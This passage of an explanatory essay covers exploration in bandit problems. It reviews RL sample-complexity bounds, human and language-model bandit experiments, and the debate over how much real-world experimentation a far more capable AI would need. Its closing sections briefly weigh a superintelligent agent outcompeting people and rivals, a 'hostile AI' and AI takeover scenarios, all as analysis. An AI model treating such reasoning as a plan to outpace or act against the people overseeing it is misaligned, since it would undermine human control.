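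In their setting, the agent gets a prompt x and produces a response y, whose reward it learns only by asking a grader. The base model π_ref is the model before this training. The target policy π* has the highest average reward after a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the base model. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any response:

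C_cov = max over x, y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

A low coefficient means good coverage, because the base model is then already fairly likely to produce near-optimal responses by chance.

The results are for linear softmax policies, which multiply the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on d features of the response. A language model with all but its last layer frozen is of this type. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm by Xie and colleagues that comes within ε of the target, with a chance of failure of at most δ, using a number of graded responses of order

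T_data ≲ d² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

Coverage doesn't appear in this formula, so an agent that deliberately looks for informative responses can learn from few grades even if the base model almost never produces a good answer. A common method that only samples from its current model and learns from the grades may need a number of grades that grows with C_cov.

Foster and colleagues then proved a lower bound on the number of responses that any algorithm has to generate if it has access to the model only by sampling from it:

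T_comp ≳ min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

R_max is the highest possible reward. The second term reflects the penalty, which keeps the target policy from raising any response's probability by more than this factor.

Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct proof, a correct proof receives a reward of 1, and β is 0.04. The target policy then produces a correct proof almost every time, so C_cov is about a billion. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs on the order of a million grades, ignoring constants and the logarithm, but must generate on the order of a billion responses. Clever exploration is therefore very useful when grading requires a slow physical experiment, but much less useful when generating responses is the bottleneck.

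The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses the base model to narrow down the responses worth testing. It needs few grades and a number of generated responses polynomial in C_cov. Under further assumptions, an agent that explores one token at a time needs good coverage only of individual tokens, not of whole responses. If a correct answer has 20 steps and the base model has a one-in-four chance of getting each right, the coverage coefficient is about a trillion for whole answers but only about 4 for single steps. The advantage is the same as finding out after each move on a combination lock whether that move was correct.

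The formula for the number of grades assumes that the features can represent the target policy exactly. Du and colleagues showed that a representation that is only approximately right can make the search exponential again.

Training can also make coverage worse. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. At first, the trained models solved new questions faster than the base models did, but by the end they had solved fewer of the training questions than the base models solved with the same number of samples. As they concentrated on answers that had worked, they also produced fewer different answers to the questions they had not yet solved.

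The base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, so it was practical to count how often each one had come up. A bonus for rare answers consistently helped the models solve more training questions. It didn't reliably improve their results on new questions until Song and colleagues also penalized answers that had come up too often.

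## How people and language models explore compared with the optimum

Psychologists and economists study how people explore by giving them bandit problems small enough for a computer to find the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. People usually do worse than that policy. But choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal arms loses almost no reward, so how much reward people lose matters more than how many mistakes they make.

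### Small bandits in the laboratory

In *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2008), 451 people each played 20 games with four arms and 15 pulls per game. The success rates came from a distribution centered on 50%, so random play would succeed half the time on average, while a player who knew the rates would succeed about 73% of the time. People's average rewards fell between those of random play and the optimal policy, and overlapped considerably with both.

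Many small mistakes caused this shortfall. For every situation a player reached, Steyvers and colleagues calculated what the optimal choice would have earned. The totals were very similar to those of optimal play from the start, so players rarely made an early mistake that ruined the rest of the game.

About half of the players came closest to "win-stay lose-shift", a rule that uses only the last result and that Robbins analyzed for two coins. The others divided fairly evenly between a rule that picks the arm with the best record and the policy that is optimal given the player's own beliefs about how common good arms are. People with higher scores on a measure of general intelligence followed the optimal policy slightly more closely (a correlation of 0.13). They didn't earn detectably more, even when Steyvers and colleagues removed luck by counting the true success rates of the arms each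 person chose.

In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods (2025) had 215 American college students play 30 games each and paid them 50 cents per success in one randomly chosen game. Every success rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely. Some students played games of exactly 25 pulls, while others played games with a 4% chance of ending after each pull. An arm "looks worse" in the table if its results so far give it a lower expected reward than another arm.

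| Game | Best arm chosen: optimum | Best arm chosen: people | Worse-looking arm chosen: optimum | Worse-looking arm chosen: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, 25 pulls | 80% | 70% | 3% | 19% |
| Three arms, 25 pulls | 69% | 59% | 6% | 30% |
| Two arms, random ending | 82% | 73% | 3% | 18% |
| Three arms, random ending | 72% | 63% | 6% | 25% |

The students lose only a modest amount through their extra mistakes. The success rates of two such arms differ by 33 percentage points on average. If the extra mistakes were equally common whatever the difference between the arms, choosing the best arm 10 percentage points less often would lose a student about 0.8 successes in a game of 25 pulls, or 40 cents. In the same game, a player who knew the rates would get about 4.2 more successes than one who chose at random.

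The students chose worse-looking arms four to six times as often as the optimal policy, but not where information was most valuable. If one arm has one success and one failure and another has three of each, both have an expected rate of 50%, but the optimal policy tries the first because doing so provides more information. In the two-armed games, students who had just used the more-tested arm chose the less-tested one less than 20% of the time.

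The students also tended to repeat their last choice, even when the analysis controlled for both arms' records. For 168 of the 215 students, the rule that best described their choices combined an estimate of each arm's value with a bias toward repeating the previous choice. Occasional lapses of attention could not explain how often the students tried worse-looking arms, because an otherwise optimal player would have to choose at random on 33% to 42% of pulls to match them.

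### A forgetful learner that looks one step ahead

Zhang and Yu reanalyzed the choices of the same 451 people in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*. They tested several combinations of a learning model and a decision rule. The combination that best matched people's choices was a learner that expects the arms to change and a rule called the knowledge gradient.

The knowledge gradient treats the next pull as the last chance to learn anything. At step t it chooses the arm with the highest value of

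μ̂(a) + (T − t) · v(a)

Here μ̂(a) is the estimated mean reward of arm a, T − t is the number of steps left after this one, and v(a) is how much one pull of a is expected to raise the highest estimate among all the arms.

The doctor in the earlier example knows that treatment A cures 60% of patients and considers every cure rate for B equally likely. After one trial of B, her highest estimated cure rate is 67% (for B) if it works and 60% (for A) if it doesn't. The average is ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633, so v(B) is 0.633 − 0.6 = 0.033. With five patients left, B scores 0.5 + 4 × 0.033 = 0.633 and A scores 0.6, so she tries B. With four left, the scores are equal, but a Bayes-optimal doctor would still prefer B because she counts the value of being able to switch again later.

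So the rule can explore slightly too little, but it needs far less calculation. With correct beliefs about the arms, it made the same choice as the optimal policy more than 90% of the time in games like those of Steyvers and colleagues. Looking only one step ahead is therefore unlikely to explain most of the players' shortfall.

Their way of learning differed more from the optimum. The learning model that best fit their choices describes a player who believes that each arm keeps its success rate from one pull to the next with a probability of only 0.81, and otherwise draws a new one. If that were true, an arm's rate would change about every five pulls and have a 5% chance of staying the same through a whole game. The rates never changed during a game, and the players had been told so in the instructions. Every decision rule that Zhang and Yu tested predicted people's choices better when combined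 with this learning model.

The evidence for the knowledge gradient itself is weaker. When Zhang and Yu fitted the models to each person separately, a forgetful ε-greedy rule, which sometimes explores at random, did almost as well overall. It matched people better than the knowledge gradient did early in a game, but worse later.

### Directed and random exploration

A person may choose an arm because they know little about it, which psychologists call directed exploration. In random exploration, the person's choices become noisier, so they sometimes pick a worse-looking arm by chance. The two are hard to distinguish in most bandit tasks, because people pull good arms more often and so know less about the bad ones. Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon Task in 2014 to separate the two kinds of exploration.

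The player first makes four forced plays on two slot machines, either two on each or three on one and one on the other, and then gets either one free choice or six. Information is useless in the short game because there is no later choice. Directed exploration is how much more often people pick the less familiar machine in the long game than in the short one. Random exploration is how much more often they pick the machine with the lower average in the long game than in the short one, after two plays on each.

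Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, gave the task to 141 younger and 157 older adults. An optimal player would make no random choices and would add a bonus of 3 points to the less familiar machine's average in long games, but none in short games. Both age groups showed both random and information-seeking exploration. The older adults sought information less in both short and long games, and the randomness of their choices increased less in long games.

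This hardly affected how well they did. On the first two free choices of long games, the older adults picked the better machine more often, and after that the two groups showed no clear difference. Over the whole task, the older adults picked the better machine 76.3% of the time and the younger adults 75.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The design of the task may be one reason. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) checked whether it helped to try the less familiar machine first in a long game. With the rewards they used, doing so never changed which machine looked better. With rewards from an earlier study, it did in 12.5% of rounds, and in about three quarters of those the machine that now looked better really was. People who explore little in this task may therefore be acting sensibly,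 because there is little to learn.

Witte and colleagues also asked whether exploration is a stable trait. They gave 236 people the Horizon Task and two other bandit tasks, and 175 of them returned six weeks later. The reliability of directed exploration was between 0.30 and 0.51, where 1 means that people kept exactly the same relative positions. A person's score in one task only weakly predicted their score in another, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.39.

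After simplifying the measures and combining the three tasks, Witte and colleagues found one stable trait, which was how strongly people's choices followed the estimated rewards (a correlation of 0.78 between the two sessions). A general tendency toward directed exploration emerged only in the second session, and it came mostly from one task. Neither tendency was significantly related to how curious or open people said they were. A single bandit game is therefore a poor measure of how adventurous someone is.

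### Poor exploration or a sensible compromise

These results could mean that people explore badly, since they try worse-looking arms too often, ignore informative ones and overreact to the latest result. They could also mean that people explore well for everyday life, where payoffs change, as when a restaurant gets a new cook, and nobody has time to calculate an optimal policy. Discounting old results and rechecking other options can lower dynamic regret, but in a laboratory game with fixed reward rates they only reduce reward.

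Zhang and Yu's forgetful learner supports the second reading. Bars on the screen showed players all their earlier successes and failures in the game, so they didn't have to rely on memory. If they still gave old results less weight, they may have expected the arms to change.

But Witte and colleagues found that people clearly failed in a task where the arms really did change, which is where they should do well on this account. The mean rewards of the task's four arms drifted throughout 200 pulls. Seeking out uncertain arms would have raised people's earnings considerably, but on average people avoided them. Forgetting also isn't universal. Hudja and Woods described 168 students best with a bias toward the last choice. Of these, 91 fitted a rule that can give recent results more weight, and 77 fitted one that weights all results equally when estimating expected reward.

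There is better evidence that people's shortcuts reflect limited computation. Witte and colleagues found that people with a larger working memory followed the estimated rewards more closely (a correlation of 0.37). Repeating the last choice saves effort, and a rule like the knowledge gradient comes close to the optimum with little calculation. So these shortcuts seem reasonable given people's limits, but it remains doubtful that they suit a changing world.

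### Language models and people on the same task

Early tests mostly found that language models explored too little. Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed this in 2024, according to *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The models tended to keep choosing an arm that had given high rewards and neglect the others. GPT-4 did better with certain prompts, and a summary of how often each arm had been pulled and its average reward helped more than a raw list of results.

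*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 people with 28 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. The player earns nothing for the presses themselves, so the task is a form of best-arm identification and doesn't measure regret.

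The optimal player is right in 67.8% of games and a random guesser in 25%. People were right in about 61%, so they achieved roughly 84% of the possible improvement over guessing. The best models did about as well as people, but for different reasons. Guiomar and colleagues separated the loss caused by pressing uninformative buttons from the loss caused by drawing the wrong conclusion.

| Player | Loss from choice of buttons | Loss from the final conclusion |
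|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Eight models with extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-5 with low reasoning effort | 7.3 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 6.4 points | 1.9 points |

Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Every model chose buttons less well than people did, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning could have been due to chance. One model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more when choosing buttons than when drawing its conclusion, so the models weren't simply giving these choices less thought. Two Llama models further trained on records of human choices performed close to chance.

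The task may favor people, because the best strategy is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one, and someone who likes to repeat their last choice will often do this anyway. But the gap between people and models was especially large when the most likely button was unavailable, so people weren't just repeating themselves. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the results don't show how well current models choose what to test.

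### Models trained to play bandits

Chen and colleagues tested whether training could correct the lack of exploration. They trained two small versions of Qwen 2.5, with three and seven billion parameters, on five-armed bandits lasting 50 steps. Some copies learned from worked examples of the optimistic strategy UCB. Others learned by reinforcement from the rewards they collected, from a score based on regret, or from a score for making the same choice as UCB.

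On average, the trained models performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, including on runs six times as long as those in training. But they did this by becoming greedier. They were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it. Some models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by dropping an arm after a few poor results, when UCB would have tried it again.

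One would expect this from training on short runs, where greedy rules like Zhou, Li and Wang's can do very well. A model that trains on 50 steps gets no reward for avoiding a mistake that causes large regret only after 5,000. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often an agent fails completely as well as its average regret.

### When the names of the arms matter

The arms in an ordinary bandit have no meaningful names, but a language model reads a description of its options, and the words can influence what it expects from them. Austin, Suleman and Cheung measured this in *Semantic Bandits* (2026), using three arms that pay 75, 50 and 25 on average. In one version, the model chooses among fields to farm, which have random names such as "f4tjo5", ranks from "Highest" to "Lowest", or descriptions from "Productive Grassland" to "Arid Desert". Misleading names swap the labels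 of the best and worst arms.

The table gives regret in the farming version with noiseless rewards, as a share of the highest possible regret. Choosing at random gives 0.50.

| Agent | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks | Correct descriptions | Swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
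| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo had less regret than UCB1, which doesn't use the names and has to test every arm. With swapped ranks, both did much worse than random choice. In the clothing recommendation task, OLMo's regret with swapped ranks reached 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option at every step. The names had little effect on Gemini's choices, but misleading descriptions raised its regret to 0.56 in the clothing task.

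Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the names as a departure from optimal behavior. That seems too strict, because outside such experiments a field called "Arid Desert" usually does yield less. The names work like a prior, and a correct prior reduces the need to explore. The models erred by trusting the names without testing them. If the arm called "Highest" yields 25, the agent can't tell whether the name is wrong until it tries another arm. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior similarly kept an agent on a poor policy.

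Testing the other two arms would have lost very few points. If the names are correct, trying each of those arms once loses 25 + 50 = 75 points. If the names are swapped, staying with the arm called "Highest" loses 50 points at every step, or 5,000 points over 100 steps. Over that many steps, the test is worth making if the chance of a swap is more than about 1.5%.

The sign of the rewards also mattered. When the same three arms gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more and relied less on the names, although the gaps between the arms were unchanged. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from ordinary text to treat a negative number as a bad result. The models may therefore have settled for a reward of 25 even though another arm gave 75.

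## The dispute over how much trial and error a far more capable agent would need

An agent far more capable than those language models would choose its experiments better and learn more from the results. The lower bounds still apply to it, but they don't determine how many experiments it would need to cure a disease or invent a machine, because that depends on which worlds it can rule out beforehand. People who think about advanced AI disagree widely about the number. A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay about the question, suggested that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, might fit 500 years of research into five weeks or into fifty years.

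### The case that experience sets the pace

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, imagines AI systems that have taken over AI research and improve themselves inside a data center. He argues that they would not quickly become superhuman at most other work, because skill comes from practice and the data for practice don't exist. The internet is full of computer code, which gives direct examples of a programmer's work, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

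A common reply is that future systems will learn from much less data. Reed answers that even a huge improvement in efficiency is useless if there is no relevant data. He doesn't think simulation can replace the missing data either, because a system can't tell whether it is improving at a task without seeing real outcomes. For example, on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also gives a reason he calls more speculative, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, which is that some facts come into existence only when people act, such as what millions of customers will pay for a product they have never seen.

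The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a related argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023). Chess has simple, fixed rules, so a computer can work out the consequences of a move, but inventors and generals can't do this. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament. Lee also imagines a student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make her superhuman, since they would mostly repeat what she already knows. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he adds that an accurate simulation itself requires a lot of real-world data. *Limits to Learning* similarly argues that AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days because playing against itself gave it virtually unlimited data, which few other activities offer.

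Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two sides in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit it: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He nevertheless expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He argues that many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He is very skeptical that an AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow one another.

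In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on how fast people and organizations change. They agree that clinical trials can hold up new drugs, but they object to ending the discussion there. They ask whether drug testing could be faster, for example if more of it were done in computer models.

### The case that reasoning replaces most trials

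*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues that trial and error is useful only because it reveals how an environment works. Someone who already knows this can work out what to do. For example, a person who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe will probably see that the center square is a good first move before playing any games. The essay concedes that in real life nobody tells us the rules, and that trying things is often the easiest way to discover them.

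A critic replied that nobody, however intelligent, could master a particular worn pinball table from a photograph, but thought that a machine could film balls rolling over every part of the table instead of playing thousands of games. The essay's author answered that far more data exist about the laws of physics than about one pinball table. AlphaFold, for instance, largely solved protein structure prediction using existing data. The author also thought that engineers could build a working rocket on the first try after small experiments that didn't involve rockets, though this would usually be more expensive than building prototypes.

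Amodei told an interviewer that with some problems in biology "you just have to try things". Participants in the online discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* disagreed about how much experimentation is needed. One pointed out that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, and asked why anyone would need experiments beyond those that established the laws. Others replied that you can't tell from the laws what happens to exist, so even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to find out what a dog is. The first commenter accepted this, but doubted that a superintelligence would need anywhere near as many experiments as people do. In another discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of Amodei's limits.

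bturtel argues in a short post that new knowledge requires exploration and feedback from the real world. One reader replies that people haven't yet combined the data they already have in every possible way, so it very probably contains patterns nobody has found.

An agent might also choose problems that require fewer trials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Lee that a smarter designer of molecules could avoid structures that depend on exact measurements and choose one that works over a wide range of conditions, like a Lego brick that clicks into place.

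### What better reasoning can change

The argument of *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* is correct for an agent that knows its environment. Such an agent has no regret if it can also compute the best policy, which may take far too long. The lower bounds apply to agents that don't yet know which environment they are in. For them, it matters whether existing data already rule out every confusing alternative, meaning an environment that looks the same but requires different actions. Existing data were nearly sufficient for AlphaFold, but only because laboratories had spent decades measuring protein structures. A photograph of a pinball table isn't sufficient, because two tables with different hidden wear can look identical.

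Reed's point about zero data therefore holds for any question on which existing data provide no information. But he also doubts that AI systems in a data center could develop a good general method of learning without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Bandit research is a partial counterexample. Researchers derived strategies such as KL-UCB by proof, and the guarantees hold in every world of the class, including untested ones. These classes are much simpler than the markets and battlefields Reed has in mind.

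Edison tested 1,600 filament materials, but that doesn't mean a better reasoner would need to test as many. If exactly one material works and the results for the others give no clue to which, finding it takes about 800 tests on average. If a correct theory instead predicts a filament's lifetime as a weighted sum of ten known properties, ten well-chosen tests would determine the weights, apart from repetitions to average out noise. Du and colleagues proved that the search can become long again when the theory is only roughly right.

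An agent can also choose more informative experiments. For example, it could film balls on the pinball table, and the doctor could learn about treatment B from 23 patients on treatment C instead of 170 on B. With Bostrom's robust molecule, the agent wouldn't need to test which remaining world is the true one, because the molecule would work about equally well in all of them. This requires that such a design exists and that the agent is right about its robustness. The design may also perform worse than one that needs careful measurement.

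An agent can't extract more evidence from an observation than the observation contains, however well it reasons. It may find a less noisy measurement, but if it has to use a given one, the KL divergence limits what it can learn from each result. More computing power also helps little in forecasting chaotic systems. If errors in a weather forecast grow tenfold every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only three days. The agent also can't discover an unannounced change that happened this morning by thinking about last year's data.

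Waiting for experimental results limits even an agent that thinks instantly. Suppose a project takes people 100 rounds of experiments, each with a month of thinking and a month of waiting, for a total of 200 months. An instant thinker running the same experiments would finish in 100 months, only twice as fast. It could be ten times as fast as people only if it needed just 20 rounds, and a hundred times as fast only if it needed just two. Amodei's doubt about a century of progress in one year amounts to doubting that so few rounds could be enough.

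### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of patients with some disease have a heart attack within a year and that a new drug reduces this to 8%. In the trial, half of the patients get the drug. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of patients they need in each group is then about

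n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of heart attacks in the two groups, and 7.85 follows from the two error rates. With rates of 10% and 8%, each group needs about 3,200 patients. If a better drug reduced the rate to 5%, each group would need about 430.

These numbers are the same whether a person or a superintelligence runs the trial. A cleverer design can reduce the number of patients needed, for example by checking the results continuously and stopping as soon as they are clear, but the inequality of Garivier and colleagues limits the reduction. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the average number of patients needed when the drug works, for any design that has the same error rates and doesn't assume the rate without the drug is known.

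| Heart attacks with the new drug | Patients in an ordinary trial, both groups | Minimum for any design |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 27,000 | 17,000 |
| 8% | 6,400 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 860 | 530 |
| 2% | 270 | 160 |

For the drug that reaches 8%, even a perfect trial design would reduce the number of patients needed by less than 40%. Testing a drug that reaches 5% instead would reduce it by more than 85%. Amodei makes this argument about medicine in general. He thinks much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from evaluating drugs that barely work, and he points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months.

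But someone first has to find the better drug. If one candidate in ten lowers the rate to 5% and the rest do nothing, researchers have to test an average of ten candidates, on about 8,600 patients in total, to find one that works. If half of the candidates work, researchers need an average of two trials and about 1,700 patients. Better judgment about which drugs to test can therefore reduce the number of patients needed by more than better trial design can.

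Knowledge from outside the trial can reduce the number of patients needed below the minimum in the table. If the researchers knew from earlier records that exactly 10% of these patients have a heart attack without the drug, they could give it to everyone in the trial. About 1,700 patients would then be enough to detect a reduction to 8%. But if the patients in the trial happened to be healthier than those in the records, a useless drug would appear to work.

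A large benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to detect. To be 95% sure that a drug kills fewer than one patient in 10,000, researchers need to give it to about 30,000 people without a single death. If the harm takes a year to appear, they also have to wait a year.

Computer models could reduce these numbers, but only if they predict what happens in patients. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

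### Evidence from science, medicine and driving

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists about their use of AI. The scientists estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

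This supports the view that experiments now limit how fast many fields advance. The scientists came from online panels, though, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. A growing backlog also doesn't show how many experiments each discovery needs. The backlog may be growing because AI proposes many mediocre ideas, and an agent with better judgment might discard most of them without a test.

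Current models seem to lack some of this judgment. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models with extended reasoning explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models, but none proposed unprompted that an effect might not exist, which people do more readily. Models that judged the ideas agreed only weakly with the experts.

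Models already do much better at some narrower tasks. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 different targets, an early step in developing some drugs. They succeeded for 14, and between 22% and 35% of the designs worked. If each design for a target has an independent 22% chance of binding, 13 designs give a 95% chance that at least one will. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 designs. Better proposals save thousands of laboratory tests in this example, but they don't make any single test faster.

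Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions with Claude and considered how much AI might speed up research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the estimated gain in scientific output at up to 16 times. With current technology, the estimate is about two times in computational fields, while laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry.

Testing can take years after a drug is discovered, as with rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. The company announced that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, received the drug in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Finding a drug faster doesn't shorten this stage unless the drug also works better or researchers find an earlier sign that it works.

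Showing that driverless cars are safe also takes a lot of evidence, in this case because serious accidents are rare. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% sure that its cars have a lower rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Adding cars shortens the time this takes, unlike the year-long wait for a patient's result. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover the distance in 250 days.

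Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even with this much experience, several of the cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and in November 2026 California barred them from freeways.

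Mathematics has had no such delays. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Nearly all the difficulty was in proposing the right candidate. In a similar case from theoretical physics, von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) describes a calculation that he had set as a challenge to AI companies and that Claude completed about a month later.

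In these fields an agent can make millions of wrong attempts without harming anyone or waiting for a result from the outside world. The successes show that AI can reason its way to answers people had missed, as the reasoning side predicts, but not how often it could do so when the missing information is about cells or customers.

### Doing better than rivals

An agent that competes with people or companies may not need a near-optimal policy, only one better than theirs. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* describes the center square in tic-tac-toe as much better than a random move, even if it isn't optimal. Such a good first guess could be enough to win.

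The lower bounds allow a far more capable agent to need much less trial and error than people do, because they limit how low an agent's regret can be, not how far it can be below someone else's. In the research project with a month of waiting per round, an agent that needs 20 rounds finishes in less than two years, while people take almost 17. The agent still has to wait for every result, but it finishes 15 years earlier.

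A more capable agent can still lose a single contest through bad luck. In Hudja and Woods's game with two arms and 25 pulls, an optimal player would get about 0.8 more successes than a typical student. But luck shifts the difference between their scores by about three successes either way, so the optimal player would win only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Over 100 games, the optimal player's chance of coming out ahead would rise to about 99%. Better decisions therefore matter most when an agent can make many of them and survive its losses.

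Rivals may also have data that the agent lacks. Lee points out that rocket companies know a lot about rockets and armies about weapons, and that armies in particular are unlikely to share this knowledge with a hostile AI. *Limits to Learning* asks whether a reader would prefer early access to the next fifty years of research papers or an IQ of 200. The answer depends on the problem. The papers would be far more useful for finding out whether a drug reduces heart attacks from 10% to 8%, because they might contain the trial results. For a discovery like CRISPR gene editing, where biologists had an important clue for 25 years before they saw its use, the higher intelligence might be more useful.

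Being better than everyone else gives less protection against traps. Suppose a plan has an untested step that nobody can undo, and a person would get it wrong half the time and the agent one time in ten. The agent is five times less likely to fail, but if it fails, it can't use what it learned to try again.
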